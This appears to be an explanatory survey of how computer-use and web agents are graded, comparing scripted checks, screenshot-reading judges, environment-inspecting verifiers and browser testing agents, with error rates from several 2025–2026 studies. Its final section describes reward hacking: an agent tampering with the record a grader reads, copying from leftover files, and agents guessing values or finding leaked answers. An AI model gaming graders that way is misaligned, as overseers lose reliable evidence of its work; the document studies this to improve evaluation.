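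Dong and colleagues examined no passes, so their audit can't show how often a script accepts a failed run. Their 15.3% is a share of failing verdicts, while the 44% from AgentRewardBench is a share of successful runs, so the two are hard to compare directly. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) count 356 successes among AgentRewardBench's 1,302 runs. If the scripts rejected 44% of those successes, they rejected about 157, or 15% of roughly 1,065 failing verdicts. The comparable figure from Dong and colleagues, counting only rejected successes, is a little lower at 10.7%. Because most of the runs did fail, a script can miss nearly half of all successes even though most of its failing verdicts are right.

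Two judge models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, labelled all 150 runs for the audit. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of them, including every run on which the models disagreed. On those 104, Claude marked the smallest share of verdicts as wrong, 7.7%, and one of the human groups marked the largest, 20.2%. The 15.3% therefore depends a good deal on how strict the annotators were.

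The audit also had the two models label the runs again without the screenshots. GPT-5.5 changed 12 verdicts and Claude changed 13. GPT-5.5 found 8 rejected successes, down from 14, and Claude found 6, down from 10. When a benchmark publishes only the text of its runs, many of its scripts' mistakes are hard to find.

### Judges that read screenshots

Each script can grade only one task. Developers who want to grade thousands of new tasks, or tasks on live websites whose databases they can't read, usually give the screenshots to a judge model.

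An early and influential judge came with WebVoyager, a 2024 web agent and benchmark. Rosset and colleagues describe it as a single call to a model that reads the screenshots and the agent's final answer, but not the full list of actions, and decides whether the run succeeded. In the original test on 300 tasks, the judge agreed with people 85.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.70. Its known weaknesses are that it may accept a false final answer and that it can overlook the screenshot that matters when a long run produces many.

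WebJudge, from 2025, addresses both weaknesses. It first lists the key points of the task, then scores each screenshot for relevance from 1 to 5, and finally judges the run from the most relevant screenshots and the full list of actions. It does not consider the agent's final answer. In one comparison, WebJudge agreed with people 85.7% of the time, compared with 78.7% for WebVoyager's judge.

AgentRewardBench reports weaker results for judges at that time. Lù and colleagues tested 12 of them, though not these two. The most precise judge, GPT-4o with the final page's accessibility tree, had 69.8% precision and 83.1% recall. Scripts' passes were more reliable than the judges', but scripts rejected far more successful runs.

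Giving a judge more to read did not reliably help. Lù and colleagues varied what GPT-4o mini received in addition to the agent's actions and reasoning:

| Final page given as | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.7% | 73.9% |
| Screenshot | 64.5% | 78.3% |
| Accessibility tree | 61.5% | 86.1% |
| Both | 62.1% | 81.7% |

The judge that was given no view of the final page had nearly the same precision as the others, which suggests that this model relied heavily on the agent's own account. The model was also very poor at detecting unwanted side effects, such as an extra item in a shopping cart. The experts found side effects in only about 7% of the runs it flagged for them.

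Some of the judges' apparent mistakes may come from the labels. Rosset and colleagues reviewed 30 runs that AgentRewardBench's experts had labelled successful and considered 8 of them failures. In one, the agent had to find an item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it chose a picture of a phone screen. Someone who only wanted a screenshot might accept that choice.

### How the Universal Verifier works

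Rosset and colleagues, at Microsoft Research and the browser company Browserbase, built a more elaborate judge called the Universal Verifier. Suppose the customer asks the agent to buy a white lamp, or a black one if white has sold out. The verifier grades the run as follows:

1. A model writes a rubric from the task alone and gives each criterion a maximum number of points. Some criteria have a condition, such as "chose the black lamp, if the white one had sold out".
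2. The model scores the rubric using only the record of the agent's actions, without screenshots.
3. It scores every screenshot for relevance to every criterion. The result is a table with a row for each screenshot and a column for each criterion.
4. For each criterion, it selects the most relevant screenshots and describes the evidence in them.
5. It uses this evidence to decide which conditions apply and to correct any assumption in the rubric that turned out to be false.
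6. It scores the rubric again with the screenshots. If a screenshot contradicts the agent's account, the screenshot takes precedence.
7. It looks for side effects that nobody requested, such as a warranty in the cart, and deducts points for them.
8. It decides separately whether a reasonable customer would consider the task done.
9. It classifies each mistake and records the step at which it occurred.

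The verifier can repeat steps 6 to 8 and take the median score and the majority verdict. One typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria used about 65 model calls, compared with a single call for WebVoyager's judge.

Selecting screenshots for each criterion keeps a brief but important page from getting lost among dozens of others. In one run, an agent reported that an image-captioning model improved a standard score by 6.2%, although the paper's abstract, which the agent had opened, gives 2.8%. The verifier caught the discrepancy.

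Most of the other design choices concern the rubric, which Rosset and colleagues credit with roughly half of the improvement in agreement with people. An early version of the grader added requirements that the user hadn't requested. For a task to find a concert and some songs by the performers, it also required ticket information, a link to the event and links to the songs. The agent's run got 5 of 9 points and failed, but with a better rubric it got 5 of 6 and passed. The early version also wrote the rubric and scored the run in a single call, and the model tended to choose criteria that matched what the agent had done.

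Under another rule, an agent loses points only once for the same mistake. One agent had to find who had the longest surname among the members of two boy bands and report his net worth. It chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick, then correctly looked up Timberlake's net worth. It lost points for the name but not for the lookup.

### Process and outcome

The Universal Verifier reports two results. The outcome, from step 8, is a yes or no. The process score measures how well the agent worked:

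process score = points earned on applicable criteria / maximum points on applicable criteria

Rosset and colleagues give the example of an agent that had to find the price of a window seat on a direct AirAsia flight. It earned 2 of 2 points for running the search, 7 of 7 for finding out whether direct flights existed, and 1 of 4 for reporting the price. Its process score is 10/13, or 0.77. If there had been no direct flights, the price criterion would not have applied and the score would have been 9/9. In their comparisons with people, a score of 0.8 or more counts as a success.

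The two results differ most clearly when something outside the agent's control prevents the task:

| What happened | Process | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The agent bought the right lamp | Success | Success |
| The site required a login that the agent didn't have, and the agent reported this | Success | Failure |
| The agent bought the wrong lamp | Loses points | Failure |
| The agent bought the right lamp and an unrequested warranty | Loses points | Failure |
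| The customer hadn't authorised payment, and the agent stopped at the checkout | Success | Success |

Customers care about the outcome, but developers also need the process score to distinguish the agent's mistakes from obstacles, such as login walls, that retraining can't remove. When GPT-5 attempted *WebTailBench*, a set of tasks on live websites, the verifier counted 63.5% of runs as process successes and 39.9% as outcome successes. Not all of the difference comes from blocked runs, because an agent can lose up to a fifth of the process points, perhaps for a wrong final answer, and still reach the 0.8 needed for process success.

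*WindowsWorld* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a different kind of process score. It gives each desktop task about five checkpoints, such as having the right file open, and scores the share that the agent reached. An agent that meets a login wall halfway through would get about half marks in WindowsWorld but could get full marks from the Universal Verifier. WindowsWorld's score measures progress, so it can't distinguish a weak agent from an unlucky one. It is easier to apply consistently, though, because deciding whether a file is open takes less judgement than deciding whether an agent tried hard enough. On 518 checkpoints, WindowsWorld's judge model agreed with people with a kappa of 0.87, while the Universal Verifier's kappa for process was 0.59 on one dataset and 0.43 on another.

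### Testing the Universal Verifier against people

Rosset and colleagues published those two datasets as CUAVerifierBench, a benchmark for verifiers. In both, the agent is Fara-7B, a small model from Microsoft. Microsoft's own experts labelled the 140 runs in the internal set. The Browserbase set has 106 runs on a different collection of web tasks, labelled by contractors, with two people for each run. These are the results for outcomes:

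| Judge | Model | Internal: false positives | Internal: false negatives | Internal: kappa | Browserbase: false positives | Browserbase: false negatives | Browserbase: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 0.31 | 60% | 12% | 0.13 |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 0.43 | 28% | 18% | 0.36 |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 0.44 | 40% | 12% | 0.26 |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 0.33 | 26% | 29% | 0.31 |
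| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 0.64 | 8% | 31% | 0.58 |

The Universal Verifier very rarely passed a failed run, but it rejected about a third of the real successes in both sets. That may suit a developer selecting good runs to train on, but on a leaderboard it would make an agent look much worse than it is.

Rosset and colleagues claim that the verifier agrees with people as well as people agree with each other. The internal set is weak evidence for this because the lead author also used it to design the verifier, running 32 experiments on it over three weeks and keeping the changes that improved agreement. The set is also small, with 59 failed runs judging by the published error rates, so a measured false positive rate of 1% could reflect a true rate of around 5%.

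The Browserbase set did not guide the verifier's design, but its labels are not independent of the verifier. The contractors first labeled each run without seeing the verifier's verdict. They then saw the verdict and its reasoning, and could revise their labels. The figures in the table use the revised labels. The verifier's kappa with the original labels was only 0.39, compared with 0.57 between contractors. Its false positive rate was still low, at 5%, but it rejected 62% of the runs that the contractors had originally labeled successful.

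The contractors changed 34 outcome judgements, 31 of them from success to failure, in agreement with the verifier. Some of these changes were clearly right. One contractor had passed an agent asked to find the cheapest used Porsche 911 meeting certain conditions, then noticed from the verifier's comments that the results showed a cheaper one. In other cases, the contractors may have deferred to the verifier because its argument was detailed. The claim of human-level agreement holds only if nearly all the changes were corrections. New reviewers could check how many were by judging the changed cases with arguments for both verdicts in front of them.

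Their other claim is that the improvement comes from the verifier's design and not from a newer model. The model matters more than this suggests. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 in WebVoyager's judge, with no other change, cut its false positives on the internal set from 45% to 10%. However, its false negatives rose from 24% to 44%, so the newer model was mostly stricter. Rosset and colleagues also ran the Universal Verifier on older models, which allows a comparison on the same model:

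| Model | Earlier judge: false positives / false negatives | Universal Verifier: false positives / false negatives |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | WebVoyager: 45% / 24% | 36% / 12% |
| o4-mini | WebJudge: 22% / 33% | 15% / 25% |
| GPT-5.2 | WebVoyager: 10% / 44% | 0% / 28% |

With every model, the Universal Verifier made fewer mistakes of both kinds, so the design helps. But it still passed 36% of failed runs with GPT-4o, so the near-zero rate depends on the newer model as well as the design. These figures all come from the internal set, where the design had an advantage. On the Browserbase set, with both judges using GPT-5.2, WebVoyager's judge rejected fewer successes than the Universal Verifier (18% against 31%) but passed far more failures.

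The choice of judge can roughly halve a measured success rate. On WebVoyager's tasks, Fara-7B's success rate was 74.6% with the benchmark's own judge and 37.9% with the Universal Verifier. Neither figure is likely to be right. If the Universal Verifier passes 1% of failures and rejects 32% of successes, as it did on the internal set, a true success rate of about 55% would produce a measured rate of 37.9%. The same correction doesn't work for GPT-5, whose measured rate with the Universal Verifier was 71.0%. Even if all of GPT-5's runs had succeeded, a judge that rejects 32% of successes would have passed only 68%, so at least one of the error rates must be different for GPT-5.

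### Verifiers that inspect the live environment

Screenshots may not show whether the agent succeeded, however well a judge reads them. A screenshot of an edited document, for example, doesn't show whether the agent saved it. Some newer verifiers therefore gather their own evidence after the run, like the judges that open a coding agent's files.

In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a verifier called VAGEN. It starts with the evidence that takes the least work to check, which is the final screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions. If these are inconclusive, it opens earlier screenshots, and if those are also inconclusive, it runs commands on the machine or operates the screen. Cui and colleagues argue that checking a task this way is often much easier than doing it. Buying a book takes many steps, but a verifier only needs to open the order page to see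 whether the purchase went through. This would also catch cases where a confirmation page appeared but no order was placed.

Cui and colleagues tested VAGEN, a verifier with tools for interacting with the environment, on runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a corrected version of OSWorld. VAGEN agreed with the benchmark's scripts on 83.1% of runs and with human evaluators on 92.9%. Much of its apparent error therefore came from mistakes that remained in the scripts after the benchmark was corrected. The other seven verifiers in the comparison were also more accurate when judged against human labels instead of the scripts, by 3.6 to 7.1 points. When the researchers removed VAGEN's tools for interacting with the environment, it agreed with the scripts on 78.5% of runs.

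Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, published in October 2026, add stricter rules about what counts as evidence. Their verifier works in four stages:

1. It explores the machine to learn which applications are installed and where they store their data.
2. It writes a list of requirements from the task and marks those that are essential. Knowing where an application stores its notes helps it find evidence, but the storage location doesn't become a requirement unless the user asked for it.
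3. It chooses one check after another, such as reading a file, querying a database or taking a new screenshot. A program permits only commands that read.
4. Fixed rules turn the findings into a verdict. An essential requirement is met if at least one lasting piece of evidence, such as a saved file, confirms it. It is unmet if two separate checks refute it. Otherwise it remains unknown.

VeriCUA passes a run if every essential requirement is met and fails it if any is unmet. If none is unmet but some are unknown, it abstains. VeriCUA can use the agent's report that it has finished to decide where to look, but not to confirm that a requirement is met.

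In one Android task, the user asked for one video and the agent recorded three clips. The agent reported success, and both simpler verifiers in the study accepted that report. VeriCUA found the three new files in the phone's media storage. For tasks that change the machine's state, it can also compare that state with a record made before the run.

Sun and colleagues compared VeriCUA with a judge that reads the final screenshot and with a checking program that a model writes for each task. All three used the same model, Gemini 3 Flash, and the reference labels came from the benchmarks' own scripts:

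| Benchmark | Verifier | False positives | Successes accepted | Runs decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Screenshot judge | 27.9% | 75.0% | 100% |
| OSWorld | Generated program | 25.9% | 78.1% | 100% |
| OSWorld | VeriCUA | 13.9% | 71.3% | 78% |
| AndroidWorld | Screenshot judge | 15.4% | 69.7% | 100% |
| AndroidWorld | Generated program | 16.9% | 84.8% | 100% |
| AndroidWorld | VeriCUA | 7.7% | 87.9% | 82% |
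| ScienceBoard | Screenshot judge | 24.8% | 60.0% | 100% |
| ScienceBoard | Generated program | 21.7% | 72.5% | 100% |
| ScienceBoard | VeriCUA | 5.4% | 60.0% | 70% |

The error rates count an abstention as a failing verdict, which partly explains why VeriCUA accepted fewer successes than the other two verifiers on OSWorld. An evaluator could instead have a person review the runs where VeriCUA abstained, about 80 of 361 on OSWorld. VeriCUA's verdicts on the remaining runs matched the scripts 88.7% of the time.

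The false positive rate of 13.9% on OSWorld is probably too high. Sun and colleagues attribute about 18 of the 28 false positives to scripts that had wrongly failed the agent. Without those, the rate would be around 5%. The screenshot judge's 27.9% may include similar cases, so the true gap between the two rates could be larger or smaller than the table shows.

The screenshot judge was also a weak baseline. It was given only the instruction and the last screen, and its output was one word, while WebJudge and the Universal Verifier select evidence from the whole run. The results therefore don't show that VeriCUA would beat a good screenshot judge.

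Sun and colleagues also tested VeriCUA without access to the machine, which gives some idea of how much its accuracy depends on that access. They gave it only the saved screenshots and actions from 1,019 runs with human labels, and compared it with judges that make a single model call. VeriCUA was right on 87.2% of the runs and a single call to the same model on 87.0%, although VeriCUA used more than 340,000 tokens per run. A single call to a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, was right on 89.7%. On the 284 hardest runs, VeriCUA was right on 70.4%, compared with 57.0% for a single call to the same model and 69.7% for Claude Opus 4.8.

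Access to stored data made a much larger difference. On AndroidWorld, a version of VeriCUA that could only look at the screen reached a verdict on 45% of runs. When it could also read files and databases, it reached a verdict on 82%, with no additional false positives. Every additional correct verdict depended on a file or an application's stored data.

Evaluators can easily arrange this kind of access in a virtual machine, but often can't on someone else's website. If an agent buys a lamp from a real online shop, the evaluator can't query the shop's database and needs the customer's login to see the order history. The evaluator may have only the recording, in which case the best verifier available is a judge that reads screenshots.

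## Whether an application built by an agent works in the browser

Agents also build websites. Suppose the manager of the lamp shop asks a coding agent for a returns page, where a customer enters an order number, clicks a button and sees the refund amount. To test the page, the grader has to open it in a browser and use it. The grader can then click the wrong thing and record its own mistake as a fault in the page, an error that doesn't arise when judging an agent's own browsing.

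A page can be correct in three separate ways. It renders if it loads and appears without errors. It behaves as required if its controls do what the manager asked for. It looks as required if its layout, colours and text match the request or a reference design. Suppose one test loads the page and records any errors, another submits the form and reads the refund amount, and a third examines a screenshot of the empty form. Each can find a fault that the other two miss:

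| Fault | Rendering test | Behaviour test | Appearance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden script that records visits crashes when the page loads | Finds it | Misses it | Misses it |
| The page offers a refund of $8 for an $80 lamp | Misses it | Finds it | Misses it |
| The button has white text on a white background | Misses it | Misses it | Finds it |

Rendering is the easiest of the three to test, because a program can record whether the code builds and whether the page raises an error. A successful build is weak evidence that a page works. In *EvoWeb*, Nukrai, Alon and colleagues (2026) had 14 models extend 32 web applications over ten successive requests each. The weakest model's code failed to build after 2.5% of requests, but its pages raised errors in the browser after 36.6%. Rendering tests find fewer problems in stronger models' applications. Build and runtime errors caused only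 2.2% of Claude Fable 5's failed tests, while wrong data caused 21.3% and styling 18.3%.

### Scripted browser tests

The traditional way to test behaviour is a script that opens a page, finds an element, acts on it and checks the result. This one uses Playwright, Microsoft's tool for controlling browsers from code:

```
await page.goto('http://localhost:3000/returns');
await page.getByLabel('Order number').fill('7731');
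await page.getByRole('button', { name: 'Request refund' }).click();
await expect(page.getByText('Refund: $80')).toBeVisible();
```

The last line is an assertion, a condition that must hold for the test to pass. Playwright's *Best Practices* recommends assertions of this form because they wait and retry. If the message takes half a second to appear, a script that checks only once will report a failure even though the page works.

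The script finds each element through a selector, such as the label "Order number" or the button name "Request refund". On an existing website, the tester can look these up. When several agents each build their own version of the page, one may call the button "Request refund", another "Return item", and a third may use only an icon. All three pages could work, but the script would pass only the first.

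Playwright advises testers to select elements by what users see, such as a button's name, rather than by the CSS class that controls its styling. This protects a script when a designer restyles the page, but not when the visible wording differs. *WebTestPilot* (Teoh, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a small test in which Playwright scripts found the right element in 29 of 40 cases after a page had changed, compared with 33 for CSS selectors and 32 for XPath, which locates an element by its place in the page's structure. The differences are small enough to be due to chance, but the results don't suggest that Playwright's selectors solve the problem.

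Another solution is to put the names in the task. Nukrai and colleagues describe an older benchmark, Web-Bench, that tells the agent to use the class name "list-item" so its scripts can rely on that name. However, such a test also measures whether the agent followed the naming instructions, so a page that works for customers can fail. Most shop managers also wouldn't specify class names.

### Comparing screenshots

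The simplest way to check an application's appearance is to count the pixels that differ between two screenshots. Playwright's *Visual comparisons* explains that the tool saves a reference image on the first run and compares later runs with it. A pixel counts as different if its colour has changed by more than a set tolerance, and the test fails if too many pixels differ.

The number of changed pixels is a poor measure of how much a change matters. Suppose a test compares screenshots of 1,280 by 720 pixels and allows 100 pixels to differ. A fault that changes the refund from $80 to $30 might alter perhaps 30 pixels, so the test would pass. But the test would fail if a new version of a font moved every line of text down by one pixel, because thousands of pixels would change, even though no customer would notice.

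Many harmless changes raise false alarms like this. According to Playwright, the same page can look different on another operating system, on other hardware, or even on a laptop running on battery power. Dates change every day, and a screenshot may catch an animation at a different moment. *Playwright Visual Regression Testing in CI*, a guide from Argos, which sells screenshot testing, recommends running all comparisons in one environment, waiting for fonts and images to load, and stopping animations. Testers can also hide the parts of a page that change, such as an expected refund date, but then the test can't catch a wrong date.

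Structural similarity, or SSIM, is less sensitive to small changes in brightness. It compares two images one small patch at a time:

SSIM = (2m₁m₂ + c)(2s + d) / ((m₁² + m₂² + c)(v₁ + v₂ + d))

Here m₁ and m₂ are the average brightness of the two patches, v₁ and v₂ are their variances, and s is their covariance, which is high when both patches are light and dark in the same places. The constants c and d keep the result stable when the other terms are close to zero. For images with brightness from 0 to 255, c and d are usually about 6.5 and 58.5.

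If one patch has an average brightness of 100 and a variance of 400, and a second is identical but 10 levels brighter, their covariance is also 400 and their SSIM is about 0.995, even though every pixel differs. If the second patch has the same average and variance as the first but an unrelated pattern, the covariance is 0 and the SSIM is about 0.07. The score for the whole image is the average over all patches, so a serious fault in a small area barely lowers it. If one patch in 1,000 shows the wrong refund and scores 0, and the rest are identical, the image scores 0.999.

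Both methods also need a correct image to compare with. They work well for checking that a change to the lamp shop's site hasn't broken an existing page. For a new page, Playwright's first reference image shows whatever the agent built, including any faults. A designer's image only partly solves this, because two good returns pages can differ in almost every pixel.

### Scripts and screenshots together

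Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *InteractScience*, combine scripted actions with judgements of screenshots. Their benchmark asks models to build 150 interactive science demonstrations, such as a weight on a spring with sliders for its mass and stiffness. Each task includes a detailed plan that gives every control an ID, so the scripts know where to find it. The benchmark then runs two sets of tests:

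- **Functional tests.** A script alternates between actions and assertions, for example moving a slider and checking that the displayed value has changed. One failed step fails the test.
- **Visual tests.** A script performs the actions needed to reach the state shown in a reference image, then takes a screenshot. CLIP, a model that represents images as lists of numbers, measures how similar the two images are. A judge model also scores the screenshot, using the reference image and a checklist of points such as correct labels and values.

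In one case, a model drew the spring wrongly but got the general layout and style right. The page's CLIP similarity was 82.74 out of 100, but the judge gave it 32.00. A demonstration of a data-compression method had a lower similarity, 75.54, but the judge gave it 97.14, so ranking the two pages by similarity alone would have put the faulty one first.

To find out what a judge needs, Chen and colleagues had experts score 30 of the pages and compared their scores with those of judges that received different material. A correlation of 1 would mean that the judge and the experts ranked everything in the same order:

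| Material given to the judge | Correlation with experts |
|---|---|
| Screenshot, reference image and checklist | 0.88 |
| Screenshot and checklist | 0.82 |
| Screenshot only | 0.74 |
| Screenshot and reference image | 0.38 |
| Code only | 0.14 |

A reference image helped slightly when the judge also had a checklist, but without one it made the judge much worse. Chen and colleagues suggest that a judge without a checklist rewards pages for looking roughly like the reference, which fits the spring example. The size of the drop is uncertain, because the published p-values imply that the correlations come from very different numbers of scores, about 80 for the first row and about 500 for the fourth.

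For four models, a page's functional score correlated only weakly with the judge's visual score, at between 0.06 and 0.31. Chen and colleagues conclude that neither test can replace the other. That is probably right, though errors in the tests also weaken a correlation. People who watched the functional scripts run on a sample of pages found that the scripts tested the page correctly in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on which model had built it.

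The judge can also misjudge an animation from a single frame, which is one of the failures that Chen and colleagues list. A screenshot of a spring can show whether it has the right shape, but not whether it swings at the right speed.

### Agents that carry out a written test

A testing agent avoids fixed selectors by reading the page before each action. *From Runnable Code to Shippable Applications* (Liang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that receives a feature to test, a list of steps and an expected result. It repeatedly reads the page's accessibility tree, writes a line of Playwright code and runs it, until it can decide whether the test passed.

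In one evaluation, an agent tested ten small applications, each in a correct version and a version with one fault, and tested each version twice. It gave the right verdict in all 20 tests of faulty versions but in only 15 of 20 tests of correct ones. In three of the five tests it got wrong, it had written a selector that matched nothing. On a calculator, for example, it searched for a button labeled "Add" when the label was "+". Choosing selectors during the test reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

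Liang and colleagues consider such false alarms safe, because they only cause an unnecessary round of repairs. Their later experiments suggest that false alarms can do much more harm. When Qwen3.5 did the testing, it failed 56.2% of test runs, partly because of its own invalid selectors. The system allowed five attempts per feature, and the coding agent had to abandon 48.8% of features. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the tester and the same model writing the code, the failure rate fell to 21.3% and the share of abandoned features to 12.1%.

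A testing agent's mistakes are easier to find when it records its evidence. *LiveEvalBench* (2026) instructs its testing agents to support each verdict with tool output or observed changes on the page. If the evidence for a failure is a selector that matched nothing, a reviewer can see that the testing agent may be at fault.

### Working out what should be true after each step

A written test often checks only the obvious result. For example, when a customer with a bulb in the cart adds a lamp, the test might check only that the lamp is now in the cart, so an application that replaced the bulb with the lamp would pass.

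WebTestPilot, the system built by Teoh and colleagues, tries to work out the unstated expectations as well. It handles this step as follows:

1. A model turns the written requirement into a condition that should hold before the action, the action itself and an expected result.
2. It defines the data it needs, here a product with a title, price and quantity, and a cart that contains a list of products.
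3. It recognises that the present cart page is the same page it saw earlier, and extracts the contents of the cart before and after the action.
4. It writes assertions in code. The bulb must still be there at the same price and quantity, the cart must contain one lamp, and the subtotal must be $25 + $80 = $105.
5. A program runs the assertions and reports a bug if one fails.

Code does the arithmetic, so the model can't get the sum wrong. The model still has to read the prices from the page and choose the right assertions.

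In bug detection, precision and recall treat a reported bug, rather than a pass, as the positive result. Teoh and colleagues added 100 bugs to four open-source applications, one bug for each written requirement. WebTestPilot had a precision and recall of 0.96. PinATA, an earlier testing agent, had a precision of 0.26 and a recall of 0.69, but it was a weak baseline because it completed only 8% of the test sequences in a separate trial on applications without bugs. WebTestPilot also found 22 of 23 real bugs the researchers recreated from public reports, while PinATA found 15.

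These results depend on good requirements. Teoh and colleagues added only bugs that affected features the requirements told the agent to use, and they excluded crashes and purely cosmetic faults. When they removed a tenth of the sentences from a set of requirements, WebTestPilot completed 70% of the test sequences, down from 100%.

### Looking for bugs without a list

Agents often add features that nobody thought to write a test for. *Framework and Benchmark for Code-Driven Agentic Testing in Web Development* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can find bugs without a list of things to check. The model receives a description of the application and a first screenshot, explores the application by writing Playwright code for up to 250 turns, and then returns a verdict on the application and a list of bugs.

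The benchmark contains 102 applications that Claude Opus 4.6 built. People and models searched them for bugs until new searches produced only duplicates and false reports. An application's recall score is the share of its known bugs that the tester reported, and its precision score is the share of the tester's reports that match a known bug. If an application has no known bugs, both scores are 1 when the tester reports none and 0 otherwise.

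The best average recall score was 42.57 out of 100, by Claude Opus 4.7, and the best precision score was 48.56, by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 4.7's overall verdicts are weak evidence of whether an application is sound, although they were right for 83.33% of all applications. The published rates imply that 79 of the 102 applications had bugs, so a tester that failed every application without opening a browser would be right 77.5% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 failed 93.67% of the applications that had bugs, but it also failed 12 of the 23 that had no known bugs.

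Hong and colleagues also compared three ways for Claude Opus 4.7 to look for bugs:

| Method | Recall score | Precision score |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code that controls the browser | 42.57 | 38.30 |
| Using the mouse and keyboard | 32.94 | 27.83 |
| Reading the source code only | 35.87 | 10.60 |

Reading the code found nearly as many bugs as using the application, but about nine in ten of the reports it produced were wrong or matched no known bug. Many apparent faults in code never cause a problem in the browser. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that some of the apparently false reports may be real bugs that the earlier searches missed, so the precision scores are probably a little too low.

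WebTestPilot was given requirements that identified the feature with the bug and described the expected behavior, while Hong and colleagues' testers had to decide where to look and what counted as wrong. The bugs added for WebTestPilot's evaluation may also have been easier to notice than those Claude Opus 4.6 made by accident. The gap between this benchmark and WebTestPilot's 0.96 therefore doesn't show that it is the better tester, but the comparison does suggest that requirements are worth writing, even for a capable testing agent.

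### Three hundred browser tests checked by people

The evaluator in EvoWeb is a testing agent that works from screenshots of the live application. After each new request, it runs five written tests. Three test the new feature, one tests how that feature works with an earlier one, and one tests something the manager asked for earlier. The agent answers yes, partial or no to each. Nukrai and colleagues randomly selected 300 of these test runs, 100 of each type, and had research engineers grade them without seeing the evaluator's verdicts.

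The engineers first reviewed the screenshots and the record of the evaluator's actions. If these weren't enough to decide, they opened the application and tried it themselves.

| How the engineers decided | Runs | Same verdict as the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| From screenshots and recorded actions | 261 | 95.0% |
| By inspecting the live application | 39 | 38.5% |
| All runs | 300 | 87.7% |

The 39 runs were 13% of the sample but contained 24 of the 37 disagreements. The engineers opened the application only when the recording was unclear, so these runs aren't a random sample. The 38.5% agreement rate doesn't mean that the evaluator would usually be wrong if people inspected every application.

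The 95.0% shows that a model can read clear screenshots much as people do, but not that screenshots are enough to tell whether an application works. If the engineers had worked only from the recordings and left out the unclear runs, the study would have reported 95.0% and missed most of the evaluator's mistakes. Other validation figures may have the same weakness. In *LongWebBench* (2026), an automatic verifier agreed with people on 89% of 455 steps, but those people also judged recordings of the browser.

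A recording can mislead because it shows only what the evaluator did. If the evaluator clicks beside the button on the returns page, the screenshots show a form that doesn't respond, just as they would if the button were broken. The engineers found such navigation errors only among the 39 runs. The share of unclear runs might also be higher for other applications, because Nukrai and colleagues had examined about 200 earlier runs and removed tests that needed dragging, hovering, sliders or keyboard navigation, which the evaluator couldn't handle reliably.

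It would help to let the evaluator answer "can't tell", as Anthropic advises for judges, and send those runs for a closer check. That check is easier than on someone else's website, because the person grading the agent's work usually runs the application too and can query its database, read its error log or repeat the click with a script.

The evaluator's mistakes were more often lenient than strict (24 against 13). It gave a full pass to seven of the 62 runs that people failed, and withheld a full pass from eight of the 212 runs that people passed (3.8%). To estimate how often new work breaks old features, Nukrai and colleagues had the evaluator repeat tests that an application had passed earlier, and 5.2% no longer passed. An error rate of 3.8% could account for much of that, so the true rate of breakage may be considerably lower.

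Mistakes on early requests also have a large effect on EvoWeb's main score, which accounts for the chance that users leave after a bad result. The score multiplies each request's accuracy by the lowest accuracy on any earlier request, then averages the results. If an application gets 0.5 on its first request and 1 on the other nine, its score is 0.50. If the 0.5 comes on the last request, the score is 0.95.

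The scores also depend on the model that runs the evaluator. Eight coding models averaged 0.579 when Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran it and 0.457 when Qwen3.5 did, though their ranking hardly changed. The evaluator is therefore more useful for comparing coding agents than for deciding whether an application is ready for customers.

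## Whether a pass was earned

Evaluators use passes as evidence of ability. A pass supports that conclusion only if the agent earned it, which means that the run met the task's requirements through the ability the test is meant to measure. Agents pass without earning it for several reasons, and each needs a different repair:

| Reason | How it might look for the lamp | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient grader | The agent promises the money by tomorrow, but the grader checks only the refunds table | Check the answer against the policy |
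| Leaked answer | The agent's instructions contain a worked example that is this same refund | Replace the example or the task |
| Open shortcut | A file left over from an earlier run lists the right calls, and the agent copies them | Start every run in a clean environment |
| Deliberate gaming | The agent can't get the refund to work, so it tampers with the record the grader reads | Protect the record, and count the attempt against the agent |

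A lenient grader passes faulty work. An agent can issue a perfect refund by using a leaked answer or a shortcut, but that gives no reason to expect it to handle a new order correctly. Whether copying from a leftover file counts as gaming depends on what the agent knew, since opening files is a normal way to look for a policy unless the instructions forbid it. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for exploiting a grader or test environment. Some reserve it for deliberate gaming, while others also apply it to shortcuts an agent finds by accident.

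Failures can mislead too, when a broken task or grader rejects an agent that has the ability.

### Two thousand traces from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service, for a total of 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. They then searched 2,184 traces from four of the benchmarks for behaviour that was not visible in the scores.

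The researchers used GPT-5 as a judge to read the traces through Docent, a tool for searching them. For each benchmark, they began with simple questions and refined them into decision procedures. The judge flagged broken instructions, failed tool calls, obstacles in the environment, recoveries from errors, attempts to double-check a result, and cheating.

On AssistantBench, whose questions require web searches, agents found the benchmark's answers online in eight cases. At least two of those agents continued without using them, so an agent that saw the answer may still have earned its pass. On CORE-Bench, some agents guessed plausible values instead of running the code that should have produced them.

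The most damaging leak came from τ-bench's official software, which includes an agent whose prompt contains worked examples. Log analysis showed that some of these examples were tasks from the test itself. Kapoor and colleagues had already spent about $1,000 on runs with this agent and had to discard them. The scores alone would not have revealed the leak, but the team could have found it before the first run by comparing the file of examples with the test tasks.

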